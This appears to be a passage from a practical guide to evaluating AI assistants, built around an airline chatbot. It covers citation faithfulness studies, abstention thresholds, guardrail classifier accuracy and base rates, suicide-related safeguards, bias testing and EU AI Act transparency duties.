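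The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because chatbots compete with them for audiences. Their findings also describe products from mid-2025, which were already improving. In the BBC's own part of the research, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. That drop is too large to be chance, although the questions and product versions had also changed. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Other organisations have since run their own tests, including Forum AI, which published *Introducing NewsBench* in May 2026. Experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots for that study. Its headline figure combines factual errors with partisan lean and links to state-controlled media, so it is not comparable with the EBU's 45%.

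*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examined individual citations. The researchers put 11,200 questions from 28 question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange to ten models with web search from five companies. They downloaded the cited pages and had a model compare 761,495 citing sentences with them. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence distorted its source or the source did not contain the claim. In 27.1%, the source was of an unsuitable type, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question.

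Models that chose unsuitable sources less often tended to misrepresent their sources more often. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources in 30.1% and misrepresented them in 12.3%. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability and 88% of the variation in faithfulness, and larger models did little better than smaller ones from the same company. Seo and colleagues suspect that the differences come from the companies' search systems, which buyers can rarely examine. Because most answers contain several citations, between 71% and 96% of each model's answers had at least one citation that failed in some way.

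The figure for distorted sources is less certain than the one for unsuitable sources. The researchers could download only 58% of the cited addresses, and they argue that their failure rates are lower bounds because forums, which often block downloads, are missing. That is plausible for unsuitable sources, but the figure for distorted sources could be too high. If a page has changed since the model retrieved it, or the program extracted only part of it, a faithful sentence will look invented.

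Checking that a link works is much easier than checking that the source supports the claim, but a working link says little about whether the citation is accurate. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited 4,863 citations that three open-weight models produced while answering open questions in biomedicine. Only 0.7% were fabricated, but 15.9% of those that led to a real paper did not support the claim. One model correctly stated that a vaccine was about 91% effective and named the right trial, but its citation led to a study of eye disease.

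The 15.9% depends on which model judges the citations and how strictly. A second model put the rate at 10.6%, and people without medical training who checked a few cases also objected less often than the first model. The first model found full support for only 37.4% of the citations and partial support for 46.7%, so a company could use the same data to report that 84% or 37% of citations support their claims, depending on whether it counts partial support. The airline should count partial support as failure if the missing part is a condition or a deadline. It would learn almost nothing from the share of working links, because all the links lead to its own website.

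### Sources that are out of date

Outdated information was one of the most common problems the EBU's journalists found. Copilot's answer to the BBC stated that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. The claim was grounded in the cited article but was almost twenty years out of date. Another Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope even though it also stated that he had died on 21 April 2025.

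Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found the same weakness in a later test. The British fact-checking charity put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes gave old figures or policies as current. They also presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An airline faces both problems, because its refund rules change and differ by fare and country of departure.

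The airline can reduce the risk by giving every passage a start date and an expiry date, and by having the search tool skip expired ones. It can then test the whole process by changing a rule on the website and timing how long the assistant takes to give the new answer. Links need similar care, because Seo and colleagues found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that no longer existed. One pointed to an official US climate assessment on a government website that had since closed.

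### Finding the step that failed

To fix a wrong answer, a team has to know which step produced it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding that step in systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. These systems divide the work among several agents. *Searchers* find and summarise pages, *researchers* turn the summaries into notes, and an *orchestrator* writes the final report. An error can enter at any step and pass through later steps unchanged.

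The method compares a faulty sentence from the report only with the text that the orchestrator received. If that text does not support the sentence, the orchestrator made it up (a *hallucination*). If only uncited text supports the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*. If the supporting text had citations but the sentence has none, the error is an *uncited output*. If the sentence has too few citations to support it, the error is *insufficient citations*. If the orchestrator made none of these errors, the method repeats the test on the agent that supplied the supporting text, and so on back to the original web page.

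Hirsch and colleagues applied it to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Citation recall, calculated over sentences that needed a citation, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit runs on a smaller model, and 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations, often precise statistics attributed to sources that did not contain them.

In AI-Q, the researcher agents were the least reliable, with mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. However, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the finished reports. Much of what the researchers wrote never reached the reader, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations. A team that tested each agent separately would have started by fixing the researchers instead of the orchestrator.

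Agents that handled a single document made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's extracts from single pages had faults in 3.8% of cases, while its summaries of several pages had them in 62.0%. One trial therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the researcher agents' notes. A separate trial added a sentence to its instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall by about five percentage points, from 64.5% to just under 70% on a set of 50 tasks, without reducing the quality of the reports. The standard errors are around four points, so the gain in recall could be chance. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts, which is somewhat firmer evidence of an improvement. These measurements rely on a model as judge, which chose the same label as human reviewers for 76% of 50 sentences.

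The airline's assistant has fewer parts, so its errors are easier to trace. Suppose reviewers examine 40 wrong answers about refunds. In 22 cases the search tool never fetched the right passage, in 10 the page was out of date, and in 8 the model misread a correct passage. Replacing the model could then fix at most 8.

### Declining to answer

An assistant that answers every question will sometimes guess. In the EBU study, the four chatbots declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier round. The study cites OpenAI research concluding that training and evaluation reward models for guessing over admitting uncertainty. A test that counts only right answers does this because a model might earn a point by guessing but can't by saying "I don't know".

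Another part of the FACTS suite gives models a search engine and shows what such a count leaves out by sorting their answers into right, wrong and not attempted. At the rates Cheng and colleagues report, two of the models would do as follows on 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 838 | 44 | 118 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 698 | 222 | 80 |

Gemini 3 Pro gives more right answers and also more wrong ones. Which model is preferable depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer is worth one point, declining is worth nothing and a wrong answer costs *c* points, the totals are 838 − 118*c* and 698 − 80*c*. They are equal when *c* is about 3.7, and above that the more cautious model does better. The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile when

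p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. The airline might set a high *c* for questions about refund deadlines and a low one for questions about airport lounges. An error about a refund deadline can cost several hundred euros, while a call to staff costs a few. The rule depends on how accurate the estimate of *p* is, and a model's stated confidence is a poor guide unless someone has checked it against results.

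To measure how well the assistant declines questions it can't support, the airline needs one set of questions that its pages cover and another that they don't. It can create the second set by removing the relevant pages from a test copy of the system. Suppose the assistant declines 85% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones. If a tenth of its 200,000 monthly conversations concern something the pages don't cover, each month it will answer about 3,000 questions without support and turn away about 10,800 customers it could have helped. Reporting only one of the two rates would leave out one of these groups.

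An assistant can also decline to answer without having searched. On a set of especially hard questions, Jeong found that one model, GLM-5.1, made no attempt at an answer 69% of the time, and that in 65% of cases it had not used its search tools. "I found nothing" is useful to a customer only if the product has looked, which the airline can check in its logs. The airline should also count a refusal as successful only if it leads the customer to a member of staff or the right form. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which released a benchmark called CitizenQuery-UK for AI in public services, recommends defining an assistant's limits and having it admit fallibility before the public uses it.

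### Right once and right every time

Most of the figures so far come from asking each question once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models each question six times. The test has 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with four closely related versions of one task.

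If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of the six attempts, the chance that four of those attempts, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With five correct attempts out of six, the single-try score is 83%, but the chance of four correct in a row is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying this figure across the four versions gives the chance that all 16 attempts in a family are right.

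The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 attempts in a family to be correct. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, only about 61% of families would meet that standard. The failures must therefore cluster in particular families, which helps deployers because repeated testing can find the weak topics.

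The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, they allowed no search, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. On a single try, the best models do at least as well at these tasks as individual human testers, who answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The results still show that a model can score highly on a single try and behave unreliably. Full Fact saw this unreliability in deployed chatbots, some of which gave different answers to the same question on different days.

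This affects the airline because many customers ask the same question. If 5,000 people a month ask about refunds after a schedule change and the assistant is right 97% of the time, it misinforms 150 of them. The airline could test the assistant on its 50 most common questions, putting each in four wordings and asking each wording four times, for 800 answers in total. It should then report how many questions the assistant answered correctly all 16 times.

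### Who answers for a wrong reply

A dispute over Air Canada's chatbot shows who pays when these checks fail. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said the policy did not apply after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within days, but did not get it.

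In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and caused the customer a loss through reasonable reliance on the chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

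Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, so the link did not protect the company when the linked page contradicted the answer. Citation precision is designed to detect such contradictions, and any reviewer who had opened the link would have seen this one.

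The decision has limits as a guide to generative AI. It does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The tribunal required reasonable care rather than perfect accuracy, and did not say how much testing would have met that standard. An airline that could produce its failure rates, its thresholds and a record of what it did when failures exceeded them would at least have some evidence that it had taken care. The tribunal also left open whether contract terms could limit liability, because Air Canada relied on its terms without submitting them. No supplier of the chatbot was a party to the case. A deployer that wants its developer to share such costs would have to agree that with the developer beforehand.

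## Safety and the detection of harmful outputs

Vendors often use "safety" to cover three different problems, and each needs its own test. *Harmful content*, such as encouragement to self-harm, is dangerous whoever receives it, and a reviewer can usually recognise it by reading the conversation. *Unfair treatment* of a group can be detected only by comparing many replies. If an assistant offers one customer cash and another a voucher, each reply may look acceptable on its own. Whether a reply is a *leak of personal data* depends on who is asking. "Your flight to Lisbon leaves at nine" is a correct answer to the passenger but a leak to a stalker.

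OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists personal data alongside hate, extremism and self-harm, and reports a personal-data score of 0.908 for the model's October 2025 version. The airline can't tell from that score whether its assistant would show one customer another's booking. It could test this by putting invented bookings into a test copy of the system, asking about them from other customers' accounts and counting the details that come back. A single safety score would also hide trade-offs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes studies in which training a model to do better on one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made it worse on others.

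### From a policy to labelled examples

An airline's policy might forbid "advice that could endanger a passenger's health". To detect violations, the company has to turn this rule into categories, specific rules within each category, and many examples labelled safe or unsafe. A reply that tells a passenger she can fly a week after surgery without asking her doctor would be unsafe, while a reply that explains how to carry insulin through security would be safe.

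Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, collected 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions, had GPT-5 extract the rules article by article, and grouped the rules into categories. For each rule they generated a request that breaks it and a harmless one that differs as little as possible. They then reworded the violations as professional-sounding enquiries, and wrote harmless requests that mention the same dangerous subjects for a legitimate purpose. Five language models checked each example against its rule, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. The final dataset has 51,000 examples in twelve languages, with separate sets for France and Canada.

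Even careful labels are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had native speakers check a sample of labels, and the speakers agreed with them 81.6% of the time. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists who rated replies to people in distress as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases. If a vendor claims 95% accuracy in such a category, a buyer should ask whose judgements the detector matches.

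### Scores, thresholds and what follows a flag

Engineers call the guardrail on the customer's message an *input classifier* and the one on the draft reply an *output classifier*. Many current classifiers are language models trained on labelled examples. Some return only a label, while others return a score between 0 and 1 for each category, which the deployer compares with a threshold. A few, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also take a written rule as input, so the airline could change the rule without retraining the classifier.

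The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as in the rule for declining to answer. If missing a harmful reply does *r* times as much damage as a false alarm, a reply is worth flagging when its probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + r). If a miss is 50 times as bad, the airline should flag every reply with more than about a 2% chance of being harmful. This works only if the scores are true probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the replies scored 0.02 are harmful, but scores often don't meet this condition. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had escaped blocking, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting its thresholds.

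A false alarm costs more after some actions than after others, so one product can use several thresholds.

| Action after a flag | What the customer gets | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A fixed message instead of the reply | A customer with a legitimate question gets no answer |
| Rewrite | A second draft without the harmful part | A short delay, and perhaps a vaguer answer |
| Warn | The reply, with a caution or a helpline number | A moment's puzzlement or offence |
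| Pass to a person | A member of staff | Several minutes of staff time |

The airline might show a helpline number at a score of 0.02, pass the conversation to staff at 0.2 and block the reply at 0.9.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose 0.1% of the airline's 200,000 monthly conversations, or 200, contain a seriously harmful reply. A detector with 95% sensitivity finds 190 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the 199,800 harmless conversations, which makes 1,998 false alarms. Only 190 of 2,188 flags are right, or about 9%. This share is called *precision*. If *h* is the share of conversations that are harmful,

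precision = sensitivity × h / [sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)].

On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Many published comparisons use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which also varies with the share of harmful items. This detector would score 0.97 on the benchmark and 0.16 at the airline. A buyer should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity separately, and use them with the expected rate of harm to calculate precision.

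Reading all 2,188 flagged conversations would take staff about 109 hours a month, compared with 10,000 hours for reading everything. The second row of the table shows the result if reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful replies they see and clear 95% of the harmless ones. The third row shows the same review combined with a detector whose lower threshold gives it 99% sensitivity but only 95% specificity.

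| Arrangement | Harmful replies caught, of 200 | False alarms left | Share of flags that are right | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 190 | 1,998 | 9% | 0 |
| Detector, then review | 171 | 100 | 63% | 109 |
| More sensitive detector, then review | 178 | 500 | 26% | 509 |

Review makes the flags far more reliable, but it can't recover the ten harmful replies that the detector missed, and it misses another 19. The lower threshold catches seven more harmful replies but takes 400 extra hours, or about 57 hours each. That may be justified for suicide risk but hardly for rude language. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If the second stage is another model trained on similar examples, it will tend to repeat the detector's false alarms.

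The missed replies are hard to find afterwards. Ten harmful replies among 197,812 unflagged conversations is about one in 20,000, so a random sample of 299 would have a 1.5% chance of containing any. The airline therefore has to measure sensitivity on test conversations known to be harmful.

### What tests of guardrail models have found

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven existing guardrail models and two of their own. The table gives results for six of the thirteen.

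| Guardrail | Plain violations caught | Subtly worded violations caught | Harmless twins of plain violations flagged | Harmless twins of subtle violations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 27% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 30% | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
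| BabelGuard-7B (the researchers' own) | 99% | 97% | 6% | 19% |

Harmful replies were harder to detect than harmful requests. The best guardrail, BabelGuard-7B, caught only 49% of the harmful replies. Llama-Guard-3-1B caught 45% but also flagged 45% of the safe replies, so its flags did not help distinguish harmful replies from safe ones.

These figures exaggerate how bad the weaker guardrails are. The benchmark includes rules from AI legislation that general-purpose guardrails are not designed to enforce, and only gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard-7B received the relevant rule with each item. BabelGuard-7B had also been trained on examples from the same collection. On six older benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B did much better, averaging an F1 score of 0.69, and BabelGuard-7B had a smaller lead, at 0.82. The drop from plain to subtle wording is still informative because each guardrail had the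 same conditions in both tests. The airline should write its own test messages in the indirect language that customers use.

False alarms vary just as widely. *Exstill* (2026) compared two new guardrails with four public ones on 72,229 items in six languages. The larger new guardrail flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The new guardrails' makers ran the comparison, and their scoring method favours every model that has a middle category, "controversial". To calculate F1 scores, they counted that category as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gave the better score, whereas an airline has to choose one reading in advance and keep to it.

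*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrails on requests, models' written reasoning and final replies. Google's ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 made far more false alarms than misses, while others had the opposite problem. Guardrails also did worse on disguised harmful requests. People can evade any of these filters, so a test on ordinary messages does not show how much a determined user can obtain.

Companies often test in languages other than English using machine translations, which can lose local expressions and cultural meanings. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by generating their examples directly in each language. Automatic scoring can also cause errors. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a benchmark for Bangla, recognises refusals by their phrases, so a refusal in unexpected words could count as a harmful answer. The paper treats its scores as indicators rather than a replacement for human judgement.

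The guardrail can also perform well on average across several languages while barely working in one of them, so the airline needs a result for each language its customers write in. If the guardrail catches all 30 harmful test messages in Turkish, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 10% on its miss rate in that language.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A passenger asks an AI assistant how many sleeping tablets she can take on an overnight flight. Someone planning an overdose could send the same message, so no classifier can tell the two apart from the text alone. Refusing to answer would fail the ordinary passenger, but giving a number could harm the person planning an overdose. The assistant could instead explain the rules for carrying medicines, refer her to a pharmacist for the dose, and give a crisis line if anything else in the conversation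 suggests distress.

A scoring system has to allow for this kind of answer. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) sorts replies to harmless but sensitive requests into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance, and counts both kinds of compliance as success. A scheme with only the labels "answered" and "refused" would penalise the most sensible reply to the question about sleeping tablets.

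Other false alarms come from the wording of harmless questions, such as whether a "bomb cyclone" will cancel a flight. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) explains that a guardrail will flag such questions if it reacts to alarming terms without considering their context. The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful ones for contrast. The harmful prompts are necessary because a guardrail that flags nothing would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

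A perfect score on XSTest can also result from an error in the evaluation. *IndicGuard* (2026), which presents a safety model for Indian languages, reports that the model refused 0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, 58.57% of the harmful ones and 58.44% of all prompts. These rates can't all be right, because only 44% of XSTest's prompts are harmful. They match, to two decimal places, an evaluation that treated 449 of the 450 prompts as harmful and one as harmless, in which case the 0% is based on a single prompt. The model refused 263 prompts, and since only 200 are harmful, it must have refused at least 63 harmless ones, or at least a quarter of the harmless prompts.

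### How common conversations about suicide are

The most widely cited figures on rare and serious conversations come from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company estimated how many ChatGPT users and messages show signs of three problems, which can overlap.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
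| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs, while the message figure also counts implicit ones. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, put weekly users at more than 900 million, and 0.15% of that is about 1.35 million people a week. The update gave no new rate, and neither did the company's two safety announcements in May 2026. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the October 2025 data for its estimate of more than a million.

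The rates are uncertain for the same reason that most of the airline's flags are wrong, which is that real cases are rare. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, a detector with 99.9% specificity would raise about twice as many false alarms as there are real cases. Counting its flags would give a rate up to three times the true one. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly, and compared the task to testing for a rare disease. It did not publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct the estimates.

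A conversation can also show signs of a crisis without containing a harmful reply, as when a person mentions suicide and gets a good answer. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grading found that 91% of replies from the updated GPT-5 complied with its desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. The 9% of replies that did not comply suggests that bad replies still occurred in the conversations where they could do most damage, though it is not the failure rate in ordinary use because OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose.

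The response to a flag matters as much as the detection. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a two-stage process like the airline's. An adult user can name a friend or relative in advance. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact, and trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they confirm the concern, the contact gets a short message without any details of the chat. Human review reduces needless alarms, which could embarrass users or lead them to switch the feature off. But the feature helps only users who have set it up. When NPR tried it, a new user saw no mention of it while opening an account, and ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested that she was thinking of another app.

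An outside test of a similar feature for teenagers found more serious gaps. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, researchers tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. The researchers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders from more than a dozen teen accounts newly linked to parent accounts, and the parent accounts received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for teen accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Waiting for such a history would reduce false alarms, but it would miss teenagers who are already in danger when they first use the product.

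NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the method, saying that links between accounts take several hours to become active and that the testers had not waited long enough. The institute replied that several of its accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. The waiting time could not explain the missed referrals, because ChatGPT should have made those in its own replies to the teenager, which do not depend on a linked account.

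### Harm that builds over a conversation

Suppose a stranded passenger asks an airline's AI assistant when the next flight leaves. Half an hour later she mentions that her insulin is in her checked suitcase, and then she asks where she can lie down because she feels dizzy. A classifier that checks each message separately would not flag any of them, but together they describe a medical emergency.

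The classifier could check each message together with everything before it, but each check could raise a false alarm. If specificity is 99% per check and errors are independent, a harmless conversation with ten messages has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one false alarm. The airline would get about 19,100 false alarms a month instead of 1,998. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a vendor's stated specificity applies to a message or a whole conversation.

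Another approach is to carry forward only the relevant facts from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that a separate model writes and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In tests of long single conversations, the company's latest safety changes increased safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the gains were 39% and 52% respectively. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

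The notes were not always accurate, averaging 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. An error in a note could carry over into a user's later conversations, and notes about suicidal thoughts are sensitive personal data. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns.

*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours without a break. However, this overall figure can't show whether the people most at risk are among them.

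### What an AILuminate grade covers

Buyers who want a public comparison of models can use AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It sends a model prompts in twelve categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons
- suicide and self-harm
- hate and sexual content
- privacy, defamation and intellectual property
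- specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law

A group of evaluator models decides which replies violate the benchmark's written standard. The share of violations determines a grade of Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent, overall and for each category. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that a good grade means the system poses no more risk than a reference set of available models, not that it is risk-free. The airline can't work out from a relative grade how many harmful replies to expect in a month.

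The test prompts are also much simpler than real conversations. Each is a single message, so the benchmark can't detect harm that builds up over several messages, and MLCommons excluded bias from the first version because testing for it requires longer or repeated interactions. According to the notes to MLCommons' French version, the prompts do not come from real users and results vary considerably. In late 2025 the benchmark covered English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. Several leading models were rated Good or Very Good under normal use, according to Stanford HAI, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

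The airline would have reason to reject a model graded Poor for self-harm, and to go on to test the whole product if the model is graded Very Good. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns against relying on the benchmark alone.

### A test for unequal treatment

The airline can test whether its assistant treats groups differently by sending it pairs of messages that differ in only one respect, such as the customer's name. For example, staff could make two copies of each of 1,000 refund questions, one with a name typical of the country's majority and the other with a name typical of an ethnic minority. They would then record whether each reply mentions the cash refund.

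| | Minority name: cash mentioned | Minority name: cash not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority name: cash mentioned** | 870 | 35 |
| **Majority name: cash not mentioned** | 15 | 80 |

The assistant mentions cash to 90.5% of customers with a majority name and 88.5% of those with a minority name. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, staff need only the 50 pairs with different outcomes, which split 35 to 15 in favour of the majority name. If names made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either name, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time. This method, called McNemar's test, also works when a model gives different answers to the same question, because random variation should favour both names equally often.

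The test covers only the difference and the outcome that staff chose. A name can suggest class, age or religion as well as ethnicity, so the airline should use many names for each group. It should also choose the main comparison in advance. If it tests twenty comparisons and treats any p-value below 5% as a finding, it can expect one false finding even if the assistant is fair.

Guardrails need the same test, because a filter can treat groups unequally even when the model does not. The demeaning-text filter, for example, could silence disabled users. The airline could send the guardrail the same 1,000 harmless questions in English and Turkish, then compare how many it flags only in Turkish with how many it flags only in English.

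## Transparency towards users and buyers

A vendor that calls its product transparent may be referring to any of four duties, each with a different audience. For the airline's assistant, the duties are as follows.

| Duty | Audience | What the airline would have to show | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they face an AI | Customers in the chat | A plain notice in the chat window | By the first reply, and again if a customer asks or disputes a refund |
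| Label generated content | Anyone who meets the content | A machine-readable mark, plus a visible label on realistic images and some published text | When the assistant generates the content or the airline publishes it |
| Document the system | The airline as buyer, and regulators | Versions, test results and known weaknesses | Before purchase and after every change |
| Explain a particular output | The customer, and staff who review a dispute | The rule, the facts it was applied to, and the version of the policy page | With the answer, and later on request |

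European law now regulates notices and labels in detail, but for a product like the airline's, it leaves documentation and explanations largely to the contract between buyer and vendor.

### Telling customers that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If a software vendor sells the airline a finished chatbot, the vendor is the provider. If the airline has the assistant built and runs it under its own name, the airline may be the provider even though it wrote none of the software. The airline should find out whether it is the provider before launch, because the fine for a breach can reach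 €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as a notice, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a banner that reads "You are interacting with an AI system" is enough. The word "assistant" is too ambiguous, so the airline can't rely on the product's name. A clause in the terms and conditions, a general statement that the website uses AI, or a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs" is also not enough on its own.

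One prominent notice that the assistant is an AI is enough in most cases. Reminders are likely to be necessary where people are vulnerable or more easily misled, and the Commission gives complaints handling as one example. A customer who has been arguing about a refund for half an hour may therefore need a second notice, even if one is enough for a customer asking about cabin bags. The assistant must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

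Providers can omit the notice if the AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person, but the European Commission reads this exception narrowly. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one, and the Commission includes helpdesk chatbots among its examples of systems that need a notice. A tool that only trained airline staff use could qualify for the exception.

When a conversation passes between the assistant and staff, a reply needs no notice if an employee properly reviews the assistant's draft and sends it as the customer's main contact. The duty still applies if an employee is merely able to step in. The simplest solution is for the chat window to show who is writing each message. The duty also covers people who are not customers. If the assistant contacted a hotel to find a room for a stranded passenger, it would have to tell the receptionist that it is an AI acting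 for the airline.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as amended in 2025, requires less of companies. A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction has to disclose it only when the customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person or an AI. Licensed professionals, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, and fines run up to $2,500 per violation. A customer who never suspects an AI has no reason to ask, which is the weakness of this approach. An airline that serves both markets would do best to show the European notice to everyone.

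### Labelling generated content

Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to give others a way to detect the mark. The provider may use a mark that the model's developer has built in, but remains responsible for showing that the mark meets the legal standard. The next section covers how watermarks and other marks work and how easily they fail.

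The marking duty covers summaries, such as a summary of the refund page, and these are most of what the assistant writes. A passage quoted word for word from the page needs no mark, because it only reproduces existing content. A translation of the page needs none either, because the European Commission counts translation as a minor alteration. Content is also exempt if people consume it immediately, nobody stores it, and marking it is not technically feasible. The airline could hardly use this exemption, because it keeps logs of every conversation.

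Deployers have a separate duty to put visible labels on deepfakes and on text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. An answer that only one customer sees is not published, so it needs no visible label. An AI-written page about the airline's carbon emissions probably needs one, unless a competent person has checked its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Checking the spelling is not enough, and the exception lapses if an AI rewrites the substance after the person has approved it.

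The definition of a deepfake includes realistic objects and places as well as people, and it applies even if the company does not intend to deceive anyone. An advertisement with a generated photograph of a roomy cabin could therefore need a label.

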